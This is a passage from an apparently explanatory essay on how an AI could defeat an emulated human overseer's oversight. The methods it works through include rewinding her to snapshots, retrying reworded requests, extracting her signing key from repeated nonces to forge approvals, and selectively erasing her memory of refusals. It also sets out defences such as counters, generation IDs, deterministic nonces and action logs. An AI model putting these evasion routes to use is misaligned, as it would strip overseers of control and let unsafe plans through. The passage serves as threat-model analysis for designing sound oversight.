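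In both cases the attacker can't extract the secret key, so every attempt has to go through the hardware that holds it. The attacker also keeps notes outside the storage it restores, so Skorobogatov could skip the codes he had already tried, and the AI could avoid the arguments the engineer had already rejected.

Gillmor's argument about erasure applies to her too. Suppose she resolves to destroy her signing key if anyone asks her about the pumps three times. If the AI rewound her after each request, she would think every request was the first. Even if she did destroy the key, the AI could restore it along with her, provided the snapshot included it.

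No source applies Apple's design to an overseer, but the adaptation is fairly direct. A separate chip would hold her signing key and add one to a count at the start of each session, before she had read the request. If the AI rewound her on Monday afternoon, she would remember nothing, but the count would go from one to two. The chip could include the count in each signed verdict, so that the water company would know if an approval came from the forty-first session. Counting at the start matters because the AI could otherwise stop her just before she refused, as the repair-trade device did to the phone. (A monotonic counter, which nobody can lower or reset, could go further and protect her whole state.)

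Apple's chip protects a phone against a stranger who has picked it up, but the overseer needs protection against the AI that runs her machines. This is more like protecting iPhone users from Apple, which Apple has tried to do for iCloud Keychain, a service that stores backups of users' passwords. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* explains that special hardware in Apple's data centres counts failed attempts to recover a backup and destroys the backup if there are more than ten. Apple says that it physically destroyed the keys needed to change the software on this hardware, so that even Apple could not raise the limit. An overseer's counter would need a similar guarantee, preferably one that the water company could check.

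### Why a limit on requests is harder to set

A correct passcode opens the phone whether it is the first guess or the 9,000th. But the engineer's judgement varies with how the AI presents a request, and each hidden refusal makes her eventual approval weaker evidence that the request is sound.

The two attackers also learn different things from failure. A wrong passcode rules out one code, and the search must succeed by the 10,000th guess. When the engineer refuses, she gives a reason, which the AI can use to write a more convincing request. But the AI isn't guaranteed to succeed, because she might not accept any wording.

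A limit of ten attempts would also protect the overseer less than it protects the phone. Ten guesses at a random four-digit code succeed 0.1 percent of the time. If the engineer approves a bad plan in 1 percent of sessions, as assumed, ten independent sessions have a 9.6 percent chance of producing at least one approval. To match the phone, her error rate would have to be 1 in 10,000.

It is also harder to decide what should count towards the limit. Apple doesn't count repeated entries of the same wrong passcode, because they give a guesser no new information. Repeating an identical request from the same snapshot would be just as useless to the AI. But the AI could reword the plan or split it in two, and a chip couldn't reliably tell that it was the same plan, so the limit would have to cover all refusals. If the engineer wrongly refuses 10 percent of good plans, as assumed earlier, an AI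 that proposed only good plans would reach ten refusals after about 100 requests.

The limit would be useless if the count of refusals reset after each approval, as the count on Apple's chip resets after a correct passcode. The reset does no harm on a phone, because anyone who enters the right passcode is already in. But the engineer approves harmless requests every day, so after nine refusals the AI could ask her to approve repainting a pump house and then start again on the dangerous plan.

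The largest difference is what happens at the limit. A phone can destroy its key after ten failures, and the owner loses some data, which may be backed up elsewhere. Deleting an overseer after ten refusals would kill a person, if emulations are people, and would discard the judgement that the water company relies on. Even retiring her would help the AI, because the overseers who are hardest to fool would be the most likely to reach the limit.

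In the earlier Beta(1, 99) model, an AI that asks one overseer 1,000 times still fails in 9 percent of cases. Suppose instead that the water company replaces the overseer after every ten refusals, and that each new overseer's chance of being fooled is drawn independently from the same distribution. The AI then faces up to 100 overseers in 1,000 sessions, and its chance of failing with all of them is (99/109)^100, or less than 0.01 percent. The replacement rule would almost guarantee that the AI eventually fools an overseer.

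An attacker could also reach such a limit on purpose. Apple stops enforcing the limits on a Mac once the user has logged in, so that malicious software can't destroy the user's data by entering wrong passwords. If ten refusals removed an overseer, an AI could get rid of a strict one by sending her ten requests she would refuse.

Deleting only the engineer's signing key would be safer. She would survive with her judgement intact, and the water company could investigate before issuing a new key. Until it issued one, nobody could get a plan approved, so anyone who wanted to block the company's work would have a reason to use up the limit.

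A waiting period would slow repeated attempts without destroying anything. If the chip enforced an eight-hour wait after each refusal, using a clock that the AI could not set, 100 sessions at a thousand times human speed would take about 33 days instead of 12 minutes. However, the one good plan in ten that is refused would also have to wait at least eight hours, which loses some of the speed that made an emulated overseer attractive.

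## Restored virtual machines and proofs that can be rewound

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer. A program called a monitor gives it an imitation processor, memory, disk and clock, and an ordinary operating system runs inside it as it would on real hardware. Companies use virtual machines to run many separate systems on one server. The monitor can save a virtual machine's entire state to a file, including half-finished calculations, and load it again later.

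A program inside a virtual machine can't tell from its own memory that someone has restored the machine, any more than the retired engineer could. Anything it might check, such as its log, its count of past requests or its last recorded time, was also saved in the file and has returned to its old value.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2005), in *When Virtual is Harder than Real*, gave an early description of the security problem. Designers of security software had assumed that a computer's history runs in a straight line. A virtual machine's history can branch, because its operator can return to any saved point and continue from there. Doing so can bring back a removed virus or a cancelled password.

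Restoring a virtual machine also erases its record of what it has sent and received since the snapshot, but an attacker who was listening may still have those messages. Garfinkel and Rosenblum give the example of S/KEY, a login system that uses each password only once. S/KEY sends passwords unencrypted because a stolen one should be useless after the login. If somebody restores the server to a point before the login, it will accept the stolen password.

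They also warned that restoring a snapshot can make cryptographic programs reuse random numbers. These programs often choose a random number some time before they use it, so every machine restored from a snapshot taken in between will use the same number. Many cryptographic methods are insecure if a number is reused.

### Browsers and servers that repeated random numbers

Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, showed that this happened in popular software, starting with web browsers. Security experts recommended browsing inside a virtual machine so that the user could go back to a clean snapshot after visiting a malicious site. To open a secure connection, a browser typically chose a secret number and encrypted it so that only the website could read it. Both sides then calculated the session keys from that number.

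Ristenpart and Yilek took a snapshot with the browser open, visited one test server, restored the snapshot and visited another. Firefox sent both servers the same secret in every trial, on Windows and on Linux. It chose a new one only if the user first moved the mouse about 100 pixels, because it drew new randomness from mouse movements. Chrome on Linux also repeated the secret if it had visited a secure site before the snapshot. The operator of the first site could therefore decrypt the user's traffic with the second, such as a bank, if they intercepted it. Chrome, Internet Explorer and Safari on Windows never sent the same secret to both servers.

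The results for servers were worse. Apache, the most widely used software for secure websites, gathered randomness when it started. By default, it then added only the time, a process number and part of its working memory before each connection. Two connections that reached a restored server at the same second on its clock could get the same random numbers. If the server signed with DSA, a standard signature method, anyone who received both signatures could calculate its secret key and impersonate the site.

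They restored a server five times in each of six set-ups and compared the ten possible pairs of runs. With VirtualBox, all ten pairs exposed the key. With VMware, between zero and six pairs did, depending on the set-up. The VirtualBox machines corrected their clocks after each restore, which should have prevented the attack, but they started answering connections before correcting them.

Asking the operating system for a new random number just before using it may not help either, because restoring the virtual machine also resets the operating system's random number generator. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG*, a 2014 paper, reports cases in which Linux produced exactly the same bits each time it resumed from the same snapshot.

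### An identifier that changes on every restore

Garfinkel and Rosenblum suggested that the software inside a virtual machine needs a way to detect a restart. Microsoft built one into Windows Server 2012. The monitor places a random 128-bit number, the VM Generation ID, where the operating system inside can read it, and replaces the number after a restore. A program saves the number and checks it again before doing anything sensitive. If the number has changed, somebody has restored or copied the machine. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, a current specification of the identifier, suggests that programs then restart their random number generators and replace any identifiers that must be unique.

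*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) explains why Amazon's cloud business needed something similar. Loading and preparing a customer's program can take up to a minute, while restoring a prepared snapshot can take as little as 4 milliseconds. Starting many machines from one snapshot therefore saves time, but they must not all generate the same "random" keys. The Linux version the paper describes lets the operator hold back work until every program watching the identifier has acknowledged the change, which would close the gap that exposed the Apache servers.

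If the water company ran the engineer's hardware, it could display such a number on the wall of her virtual office. She would memorise it when she started work. After a rewind she would remember the old number and see a new one, so she would know that someone had restored her, though not how often.

This fails if the attacker supplies the number. According to *Virtual Machine Generation ID Device*, part of the documentation for the widely used virtual machine monitor QEMU, the software that manages the machine uses the number to notify the operating system inside. In the overseer's case the AI runs that software, so it can load the nine o'clock snapshot and leave the number on the wall unchanged. The engineer therefore couldn't treat an unchanged number as proof that no snapshot had been restored, even though the number works as intended on an honest server. A number from the water company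 would be better evidence, but only if the AI could not replay an old one.

### How two answers reveal a secret key

Repeated random numbers can also expose the engineer's signing key. Schnorr's identification protocol illustrates this risk. It lets a prover show a verifier that she holds a secret key x without revealing the key.

This example uses small numbers. The protocol replaces each power of 2 with its remainder after division by 23. These remainders repeat every 11 steps, so the protocol calculates exponents modulo q = 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The prover's secret is x = 7. Her public key is 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. In practice q has dozens of digits, and with numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the public key to x.

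1. The prover picks a random number k, here 3, and sends 2^k, which is 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c, here 2.
3. The prover answers with s = k + c·x mod q. Here 3 + 2·7 = 17, which leaves 6.
4. The verifier checks that 2^s equals 2^k times the public key to the power c. Both sides leave a remainder of 18, so the answer is correct.

The answer doesn't give x away, because the verifier doesn't know k. But suppose the verifier can rewind the prover to the moment after the first step. Her k is still 3. The verifier now sends the challenge 5, and she answers 3 + 5·7 = 38, which leaves 5. The verifier has two equations:

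6 = k + 2x mod 11

5 = k + 5x mod 11

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes k and leaves -1 = 3x, which is the same as 10 = 3x modulo 11. Multiplying both sides by 4 gives 40 = 12x, which reduces to 7 = x modulo 11. The verifier now has the secret key, x = 7, after a single rewind.

Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues (2001), in *Identification Protocols Secure against Reset Attacks*, point out that the same attack works on every identification protocol based on a proof of knowledge. It works because cryptographers define a prover as "knowing" a secret if an efficient algorithm could extract the secret by questioning and rewinding the prover. Normally nobody can rewind the prover, so the algorithm exists only in the security proof, but an attacker who can rewind the prover can run the algorithm and extract the secret. Bellare and colleagues were thinking of smart cards, which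 a thief might return to their initial state by disconnecting the battery.

Schnorr and DSA signatures use similar arithmetic, except that the signer calculates the challenge from the document. Two different documents signed with the same k therefore reveal the key.

Rewinding an overseer may leak a signing key held inside her. Suppose the nine o'clock snapshot already contains the random number that the engineer's software will use for her next signature. The AI presents the pump plan, and she signs a refusal that quotes it. The AI rewinds her, changes a sentence in the plan and gets another signed refusal. It can now calculate her key from the two refusals and sign the approval itself. This works even if she is careful, because the AI never has to persuade her of anything. Encrypting her memory doesn't help, because the AI needs only the signatures she sends out.

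Having her sign a random number with each verdict, as the water company does as a precaution, would make this easier. The AI would get two different documents if the numbers differed, even if the plan and the verdict were the same.

No source describes this attack on an overseer. It works only if the signature method is of this kind and the AI restores the source of k along with her, with nothing new mixed in before she signs. A separate signing chip that kept its own random number generator running through her rewinds would prevent it.

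Better software could also prevent this. Ristenpart and Yilek propose mixing the random number with all the inputs to the signature, including the secret key and the document. They use HMAC, a standard function whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the secret input. If a restore repeats the random number but the document has changed, k changes too. In the example, the second answer might use k = 9 instead of 3. The answer is then 9 + 5·7 = 44, which leaves a remainder of 0, and the attacker's subtraction gives the wrong value, x = 9. If the document hasn't changed, the signature is identical and the attacker learns nothing new. They added this method to OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, and measured little loss of speed.

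### Proofs that survive resets

A signer can calculate k from the document because she has the whole document before she starts, but Schnorr's prover can't calculate k from the challenge because she has to send 2^k before she sees it.

Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (1999), in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, found a way around this for zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. More precisely, the verifier could have produced something indistinguishable from what it sees during the conversation, even without the prover. A resettable proof keeps this property even if the verifier repeatedly returns the prover to its initial state and makes it reuse the same random numbers.

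The basic idea is to make the verifier choose first:

1. The verifier sends its challenge in a sealed form, called a commitment, which it can open later but cannot change.
2. The prover feeds the statement and the sealed challenge into a secret function whose outputs look random to everyone else. It uses the output in place of random numbers.
3. The proof continues as usual. The prover answers only if the verifier opens the commitment correctly.

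If the verifier rewinds the prover and sends the same sealed challenge, the prover repeats its earlier answer. If the verifier seals a different challenge, the prover's numbers change too, as they would in a new conversation. The verifier therefore never gets answers to two different challenges based on the same k, which it would need to calculate x.

Canetti and colleagues proved that resettable proofs exist for every statement in NP, the class of statements whose proofs a computer can check quickly. They assumed that certain problems, such as working back from 2^x to x with large numbers, are hard. The prover doesn't have to remember earlier conversations or generate new random numbers, so even a smart card that an attacker can reset could use such a proof.

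These proofs can't directly replace Schnorr's protocol, because they are not proofs of knowledge. If the verifier could extract the prover's secret by rewinding the prover, the proof would not be secure against resets. In one alternative from Bellare and colleagues, the prover identifies herself by signing a random document that the verifier chooses. The signature method has to be deterministic, so that the same document always gets the same signature.

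### A fixed answer to a fixed request

These methods could protect the engineer's signing key but not her judgement. When the AI tries to convince her that a plan is safe, she is the verifier and the AI is the prover. Barak, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Lindell studied this reversed problem, in which the attacker resets the verifier, in a 2001 paper that Canetti and colleagues list as a follow-up to their own. The aim is to preserve soundness, the guarantee that the verifier will almost never accept a false statement.

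Part of the cryptographic remedy could also work for the emulated engineer. Her designers could restart her from the same snapshot for every request, fix the timing of every message, and use a secret function to calculate any simulated noise in her neurons from the request. The AI would then gain nothing by repeating the same request.

But the AI can still vary the request. Cryptographers can tolerate this because they can set the chance of a false proof passing far lower than anyone can set an engineer's error rate. If that chance is 1 in 2^128, an attacker who tries a billion variations every second for the age of the universe will almost certainly fail.

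The water company could require a standard form to reduce the number of versions, but even a few small details would allow many. If a plan has ten details that don't affect how dangerous it is, with two options for each, the AI can submit 1,024 versions. At an error rate of 1 percent, about ten of them would be approved.

### Restored software agents

Programmers already rewind AI agents, language models that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and payment services. They save checkpoints so that an agent can resume after a crash. Several works from 2026 examine what can go wrong, though most are preprints, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

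In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a payment at a simulated bank, then restored it to a checkpoint just before the payment. The agent paid again in all ten trials. It never paid twice in ten runs without a restore. The bank would have recognised a repeated reference number, but the restored agent generated a new one.

Language models often word their answers differently on a second run, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to graphics processors, whose rounding can vary between runs. An emulation run on such processors might have the same problem, and tiny differences in the emulated brain could grow until the engineer gave a different verdict on an identical request. Her designers could promise a fixed answer only if they made the arithmetic exactly reproducible.

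In the same experiments, a restored agent again held a single-use approval it had already used. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it in both trials, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it. The water company would need such a list too, or the AI could use the engineer's approval of a single pump test to run the test twice.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five agent systems in 1,735 runs. They restored each agent to a random checkpoint and, where its next steps involved chance, had it repeat them three times. In 67.7 percent of runs, they found a difference that could affect the task's outcome. This criterion is broad and doesn't show how often the new outcome would be harmful.

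They also describe the general form of the reset attack, which they call "retry amplification". In their example, an agent runs a random selection of tests before releasing a program. The tests find a fault, but the agent crashes before recording the result. After the restore, it selects different tests, which may miss the fault. Wu and colleagues did not measure how many rollbacks this would take in practice.

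Keeping a record is harder for agents than for a passcode chip. In a separate test of 96 tasks, Wu and colleagues interrupted agents between taking an action and recording it. Agents that acted first went wrong in 90 cases, typically because they repeated the action after the restore. Agents that recorded the action first went wrong in 93, because the record showed an action they had never taken. A counter of the engineer's sessions can safely count each session before it starts, since an interruption would only make the count one too high.

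Developers who restore agents for ordinary reasons want them to learn from the failed attempt. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint and gives it information from its previous attempts. An honest operator who restored the engineer after a hardware fault could likewise give her a record of the sessions she had lost. She would have to trust the operator to give her the whole record.

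Zheng and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't depend on the agent's memory. A program between the agent and its tools would log every irreversible action. After a restore, a language model would compare each new request with the logged actions. If the request meant the same thing as a logged action, the program would return the old result instead of repeating the action. Otherwise, it would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch.

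The water company could adapt this to the engineer's verdicts by keeping the log itself and returning her earlier refusal whenever the AI submitted the same plan in new words. This would make it harder for the AI to gain by varying its request. But Zheng and colleagues have not built their system, and they acknowledge that its language model could make mistakes or that an attacker could deceive it. The model would also have to recognise real improvements, because the engineer ought to hear the plan again if, for example, the AI added the missing manual override.

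## Erasing one memory: amnesic patients and animal experiments

To erase selectively instead of rewinding, the AI has to remove the engineer's memory of the two hours about the pumps and keep her memory of Tuesday. Nobody has done this to a person, but people sometimes lose a few hours of memory to illness or drugs, and neuroscientists have weakened and restored particular memories in rats and mice.

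### Conversations that people don't retain

In transient global amnesia, a person suddenly stops forming lasting memories, on average for six to eight hours. According to the *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology*, patients retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds. They are awake and can still talk, cook or drive, but they seem perplexed and keep asking what time it is and what is going on. After the attack, they have a permanent memory gap of several hours.

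*Forgetting the Unforgettable*, a clinical review, gives "How did I get here?" as a typical question and reports that patients can still reason and calculate. Like a rewound overseer, they think clearly and hear each answer as if for the first time. The case report *Transient Global Amnesia Associated with an Acute Infarction at the Cingulate Gyrus* describes the repeated questions as "stereotyped behavior", but this is a doctor's description, and no study seems to have measured how closely a patient's words match from one repetition to the next. Transient global amnesia is therefore weak evidence that a person who forgets a request would give the same answer again.

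No study seems to have measured how well patients understand, during an attack, that they have a memory gap. Their perplexity suggests they notice something is wrong. But an attack usually also blocks some memories from the hours or days before it. That would confuse anyone, and the rewound engineer has no such gap.

Some sedatives have a similar effect on memory. In the trial *Recovery of memory retention after anesthesia with remimazolam*, doctors randomly gave surgical patients either propofol or remimazolam, a relative of the common sedative midazolam. Both groups kept their memories from before the anaesthetic, but only the propofol group remembered the period after it, when patients were awake enough to say their own names. Remimazolam seems to have prevented new memories from forming without removing old ones.

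This kind of amnesia is unreliable. In *Amnesia after Midazolam and Ketamine Sedation in Children*, many children forgot their dental treatment, but others described it in detail from beginning to end. *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia* calls the effect of the usual midazolam doses "neither complete nor predictable". It also warns that a patient can go through something distressing and be unable to report it afterwards.

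The drugs suggest a shortcut. If the AI could switch off an emulated brain's plasticity before presenting the plan, there would be no lasting memory to find and remove later. The engineer would still need enough short-term memory to follow a two-hour discussion, which patients with transient global amnesia don't have. She would also lose everything else from those two hours, and might notice the gap the next day.

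### Learning without remembering

People can also lose the memory of an event but keep something they learned from it. A famous anecdote from 1911 describes an informal test of one amnesic patient. The Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked her while shaking her hand. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* recounts that she was later reluctant to shake hands with him but had no specific memory of the pin.

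The evidence for skills is better. Henry Molaison (H.M.) could form almost no new conscious memories after a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus, which people need to remember events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star that he could see only in a mirror. Over three days he made fewer and fewer mistakes, although he didn't remember practising. According to *Like a rolling stone*, a review of psychotherapy for people with amnesia, patients with profound amnesia can also learn whether an experience was good or bad and base decisions on it.

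*Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* (Feinstein, Duff and Tranel, 2010) tested whether a feeling can outlast the memory of its cause. A handful of patients with severe amnesia from damage to the hippocampus watched sad film clips. Five to ten minutes later they remembered few or no details of the clips, but their increased sadness lasted much longer. Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event* reports that the feelings lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and that happy clips on another day had a similar effect.

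*Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer Disease* (Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel, 2014) compared 17 people who probably had Alzheimer's disease with 17 healthy people. Four of the patients couldn't recall a single detail of the sad films they had watched. All four still felt sad after the memory test, and three did half an hour later, according to Discover's *the memory fades the emotion remains*.

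Half an hour is short enough that if the AI erased Monday's session on Wednesday, the engineer's annoyance at the plan would probably have faded already. Her learned distrust might last much longer, as it did for Claparède's patient. The patients in these studies lost their memories through brain damage that spared other kinds of learning. A careful attacker could try to remove that learning too, but would have to know where it was stored.

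### How a brain stores a memory

An engram is the set of cells and connections that carries a memory. An experience activates and changes some neurons. When part of the experience recurs, the same neurons become active again and the memory returns. The German biologist Richard Semon introduced the term in 1904. *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*, a 2025 review, reports that researchers largely gave up looking for engrams after Karl Lashley failed to find them in rat brains.

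An engram is spread over many cells, not kept in the one place Lashley was looking for. Its neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bumps that grow when the synapse gets stronger and shrink when it gets weaker. Researchers can now find the neurons that were active during an experience and give them a protein that responds to light. They can switch these cells on with an optical fibre, or change the strength of their synapses, and see what the animal does.

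### Switching memories off and on in rodents

In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014) gave rats a memory whose location the researchers already knew. They put a light-sensitive protein into neurons that carry sound signals to the amygdala, a region essential for learned fear. Then, in place of a warning tone, they shone light on these neurons just before shocking the rat's foot. The rats had learned to press a lever for a reward, and a frightened rat presses less. Two days after the shocks, the light alone made 12 rats press much less.

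The researchers then sent 900 pulses of light to the same neurons, one per second, a pattern that weakens synapses. The next day the light no longer frightened the rats. Nabavi and colleagues then sent five bursts of 100 pulses, at 100 pulses per second, a pattern that strengthens synapses, and a day later the fear was back. They removed and restored the fear a second time in the same rats. In rats that had not learned to link the light with a shock, the bursts caused no fear, so the bursts probably restored an old memory rather than making a new one.

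*Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, a later study in mice, shows that part of a memory can survive this treatment. The weakening pulses reduced the animals' fear of a warning tone for up to 14 days, but didn't reduce their fear of the place where the shocks had happened. The engineer might similarly forget the plan but still feel uneasy in the virtual room where she discussed it.

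In 2015, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues erased a skill that mice had learned. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) describes how the team designed a protein that marks recently grown spines and makes them shrink under blue light. After mice had learned to stay on a rotating rod, the researchers shone blue light on their motor cortex. The mice got worse at the task, and the mice that had improved most lost the most skill. Mice without the protein kept their skill under the same light.

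The erasure was also fairly precise. Shrinking the spines that had grown while mice learned to walk along a beam did not affect their skill on the rod. UNC School of Medicine's *erasing memories of mice with a beam of light* reports that 10 to 20 percent of the neurons had marked spines, about 100 each. According to the review *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*, the light worked immediately after training or a day later, but not after two days. By then the protein was apparently marking spines that had grown for other reasons.

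### Memories that come back

Also in 2015, Susumu Tonegawa's group at MIT found that a memory can seem lost and still be in the brain, in an experiment that Hoshiba and colleagues describe in the same review. The researchers gave mice shocks in a box and then injected a drug that stops cells from making the proteins they need to strengthen synapses long-term. The next day, the drugged mice showed much less fear of the box than mice that hadn't received the drug. The drugged mice's synapses had not strengthened either.

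But the researchers had labelled the neurons in the hippocampus that were active during the shocks. When they put the mice in a different box and switched these neurons on with light, the treated mice froze in fear as much as the untreated ones. Back in the original box, the treated mice again showed little fear. The connections between the labelled cells had survived the drug. Tonegawa's group suggests that the pattern of connections stores the memory, while stronger synapses help ordinary reminders trigger it.

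A weakened memory can also recover without such direct stimulation of the original cells. In *Interplay between α2-chimaerin and Rac1 activity determines dynamic maintenance of long-term memory*, researchers weakened a memory in mice four days after training, and by day seven it had recovered partly or completely. For an attacker, this means that a refusal that seems to be gone might return a few days later. Reactivating the cells involved also restored memories in *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, where mice that had forgotten another mouse after too little sleep recognised it again.

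Recent work also suggests that a memory becomes harder to disturb with time. In the preprint *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting* (An, Yang and Wang, 2026), mice learned where an object was and then explored somewhere new. Mice that explored soon after learning forgot where the object was, and cells from the new experience had entered the core of the old memory's network. When mice explored later, the new cells stayed at the edge of the network and the memory survived. An AI that controlled the engineer's surroundings could try something similar by giving her an absorbing new problem at eleven o'clock, but this seems unlikely to make her forget a two-hour argument.

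Almost all of these experiments concern simple memories, usually frightening ones. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* observes that the field's main principles come almost entirely from studies of aversive memories. A rat that has learned to fear a light has no reasons for its fear and can't communicate it to others in words. The experiments make selective erasure plausible in principle, but they provide little evidence about how to erase the memory of an argument.

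### Finding the refusal in an emulated brain

Unlike these researchers, an attacker with full access to an emulation wouldn't have to insert proteins in advance, because it could read the strength of every connection directly. It could compare a snapshot from nine o'clock with one from eleven and list everything that had changed. It could also set each connection to an exact value, whereas light pulses only strengthen or weaken synapses.

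The number of connections wouldn't be much of an obstacle. If the two hours changed 100 connections in one neuron out of every 10,000, the AI would have to edit about 860 million of them, which is a small job for a computer that can run a brain. (The share of neurons is a guess.)

Knowing what to change is much harder. If the AI reversed every change since nine o'clock on Monday at eleven that morning, it would restore the nine o'clock snapshot. But by Wednesday, the engineer's later experiences have altered some of the same connections. Resetting these to their Monday morning values would damage what she learned on Tuesday, while leaving them alone would preserve part of her memory of Monday. The mice that learned two tasks used overlapping sets of cells for them, though the sets of spines overlapped less.

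The memories also depend on each other in ways that a list of connections doesn't show. Suppose the engineer decided on Monday evening to look for missing overrides in every plan. On Tuesday she found one in a plan for a valve and told a colleague it was "the same problem as yesterday". If the AI deletes only Monday's session, she will remember making that remark but not what she meant by it. If it deletes the remark too, she may wonder why she examined the valve so closely. If it also deletes her new habit, her work on Tuesday will no longer make sense to her. The AI would have to trace all of these effects until nothing left in her memory led back to the pumps.

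No experiment shows how far such links extend in a person. They would probably extend further from a plan that shocked her than from a dull request she refused in five minutes. The refusals an attacker most wants to remove may therefore be the hardest to remove cleanly.

### Whether she would notice

An overseer might be able to use these remnants as an alarm. Guzmán-Vélez and colleagues give this idea some support. In a passage that Discover quotes, they suggest that an unexplained emotion, especially a negative one, makes people search for its cause. An engineer who knew about selective erasure might consider it as a possible cause. If she felt a strong distrust of the water plan on what seemed to be her first reading, she could stop and ask the water company whether she had seen it before.

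However, people often have unexplained moods. Suppose that the AI erases something on one day in a hundred, and that she feels an odd unease on half of the days after an erasure and on one ordinary day in ten. When she feels uneasy, the chance that the AI has erased something is about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but any alarm based on moods will have the same weakness if erasures are rare. Her unease would justify a phone call but little more. She may also find a false explanation, such as a bad night's sleep, and stop searching.

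More specific remnants, such as an unexplained note about pumps in her own words or a clear memory of saying "the same problem as yesterday", would be better evidence because they are hard to explain by tiredness. But an attacker would also look for these remnants first.

A stronger objection is that the AI can rewind her whenever an erasure fails. If she becomes suspicious on Wednesday afternoon, the AI can load her state from before the edit and try different edits until she doesn't notice one. It can also return her to nine o'clock on Monday instead of editing her memories, which leaves nothing in her mind to notice. Anyone who can rewrite her memories can almost certainly store an old copy of them.

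The remnants therefore protect her only against an attacker that can't rewind or has a reason not to. It might have no snapshot from before the request, for example because it took over her computers on Tuesday. Or it might avoid rewinding because an outside check would reject old states but miss an edit to the current one. Designers shouldn't count on either situation. An overseer should still report these feelings, since reporting takes little effort and some attackers will be careless, but the absence of a report is almost no evidence that nobody has tampered with her.

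### Why an attacker might still erase

The main reason to erase a memory instead of rewinding is to keep the memories that came after it. On Tuesday the engineer approved three routine plans and promised the water company a report on the valve by Friday. If the AI rewinds her to Monday, she will remember none of this. The company would notice the gap as soon as it mentioned the report, even if it kept no formal record of her sessions. After a successful erasure, she could still talk about Tuesday normally and would seem unchanged to the company.

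The AI could also avoid editing altogether by rewinding her to Monday morning and taking her through Monday and Tuesday again with the same messages, leaving out the pump plan. At a thousand times human speed, the two working days would take about a minute. She would then have real memories of a Tuesday, with no damaged connections or stray remarks about pumps.

But she might behave differently the second time. Without Monday's refusal she might not look for a missing override in the valve plan, and would then approve a plan that the company knows she rejected. The AI could repeat the two days with small changes until her answers matched the ones she had already given, but matching them gets harder with every conversation she has had with outsiders. For a gap of a day or two, repeating the days is probably easier than editing a memory, because the AI only has to control what she sees and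 hears. After six months of work with the water company, erasure would look more attractive, although the memory would also have had six months to become entangled with her other memories.

An AI that could edit her mind this well might simply plant the belief that the plan is safe, though the animal experiments suggest that this would be harder than deleting a refusal. Nabavi and colleagues used pulses to restore a learned fear in rats, but the same pulses did nothing in rats that had no such memory. Other researchers have given mice false fears by reactivating the memory of one place while shocking them in another, but this method still requires a real memory and a real shock. The AI would also have to plant reasons for the belief, in case the company asked her about it.

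The AI might leave some remnants on purpose. Suppose the overseer accepted half of the plan and then refused the rest. If the AI erased her refusal but left a vague sense that the plan was familiar and mostly sound, she might approve it more readily the next time. No study has tested this with a deleted argument, but some amnesic patients kept a feeling after forgetting what caused it, which suggests that it could work.

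If the AI had to ask many times, however, remnants of the erased memories could build up. Forty erasures might each leave a little distrust, so that she became harder to persuade without knowing why. Rewinding returns her to exactly the same state every time, so a given request always has the same chance of fooling her. An AI that could do both would therefore probably rewind her between attempts made on the same morning, and save erasure for an old refusal, where rewinding would lose months of her work.

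## Deciding without knowing how often one has been asked

The engineer can't detect a rewind, but she can know that one is possible and take that into account when deciding how strict to be. She must decide without knowing whether this is her first session on the plan or her ten-thousandth. Game theorists have argued since the 1990s about a driver who faces a milder form of this problem.

### The absent-minded driver

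Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

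Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness, and it can also be useful. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that developers who test an AI in a simulation need it not to know whether it is in a test, so it must also forget earlier tests. This reverses the roles in the engineer's case, because the AI is the one that forgets.

No fixed decision gets the driver home. If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He does better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 - p) and ends up at the motel with probability p^2. His expected payoff is

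4p(1 - p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2

This is highest where its slope, 4 - 6p, is zero. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

The plan works only if he makes a new random choice at each junction. If his random numbers repeated, as an emulation's might after a rewind, he would do the same thing at both junctions and never get home.

### Whether to change the plan on the road

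Suppose the driver adopts this plan and comes to a junction. Every trip passes the first junction and two thirds of trips reach the second, so three out of every five junctions he sees are first junctions. He therefore assigns a probability of 3/5 to being at the first.

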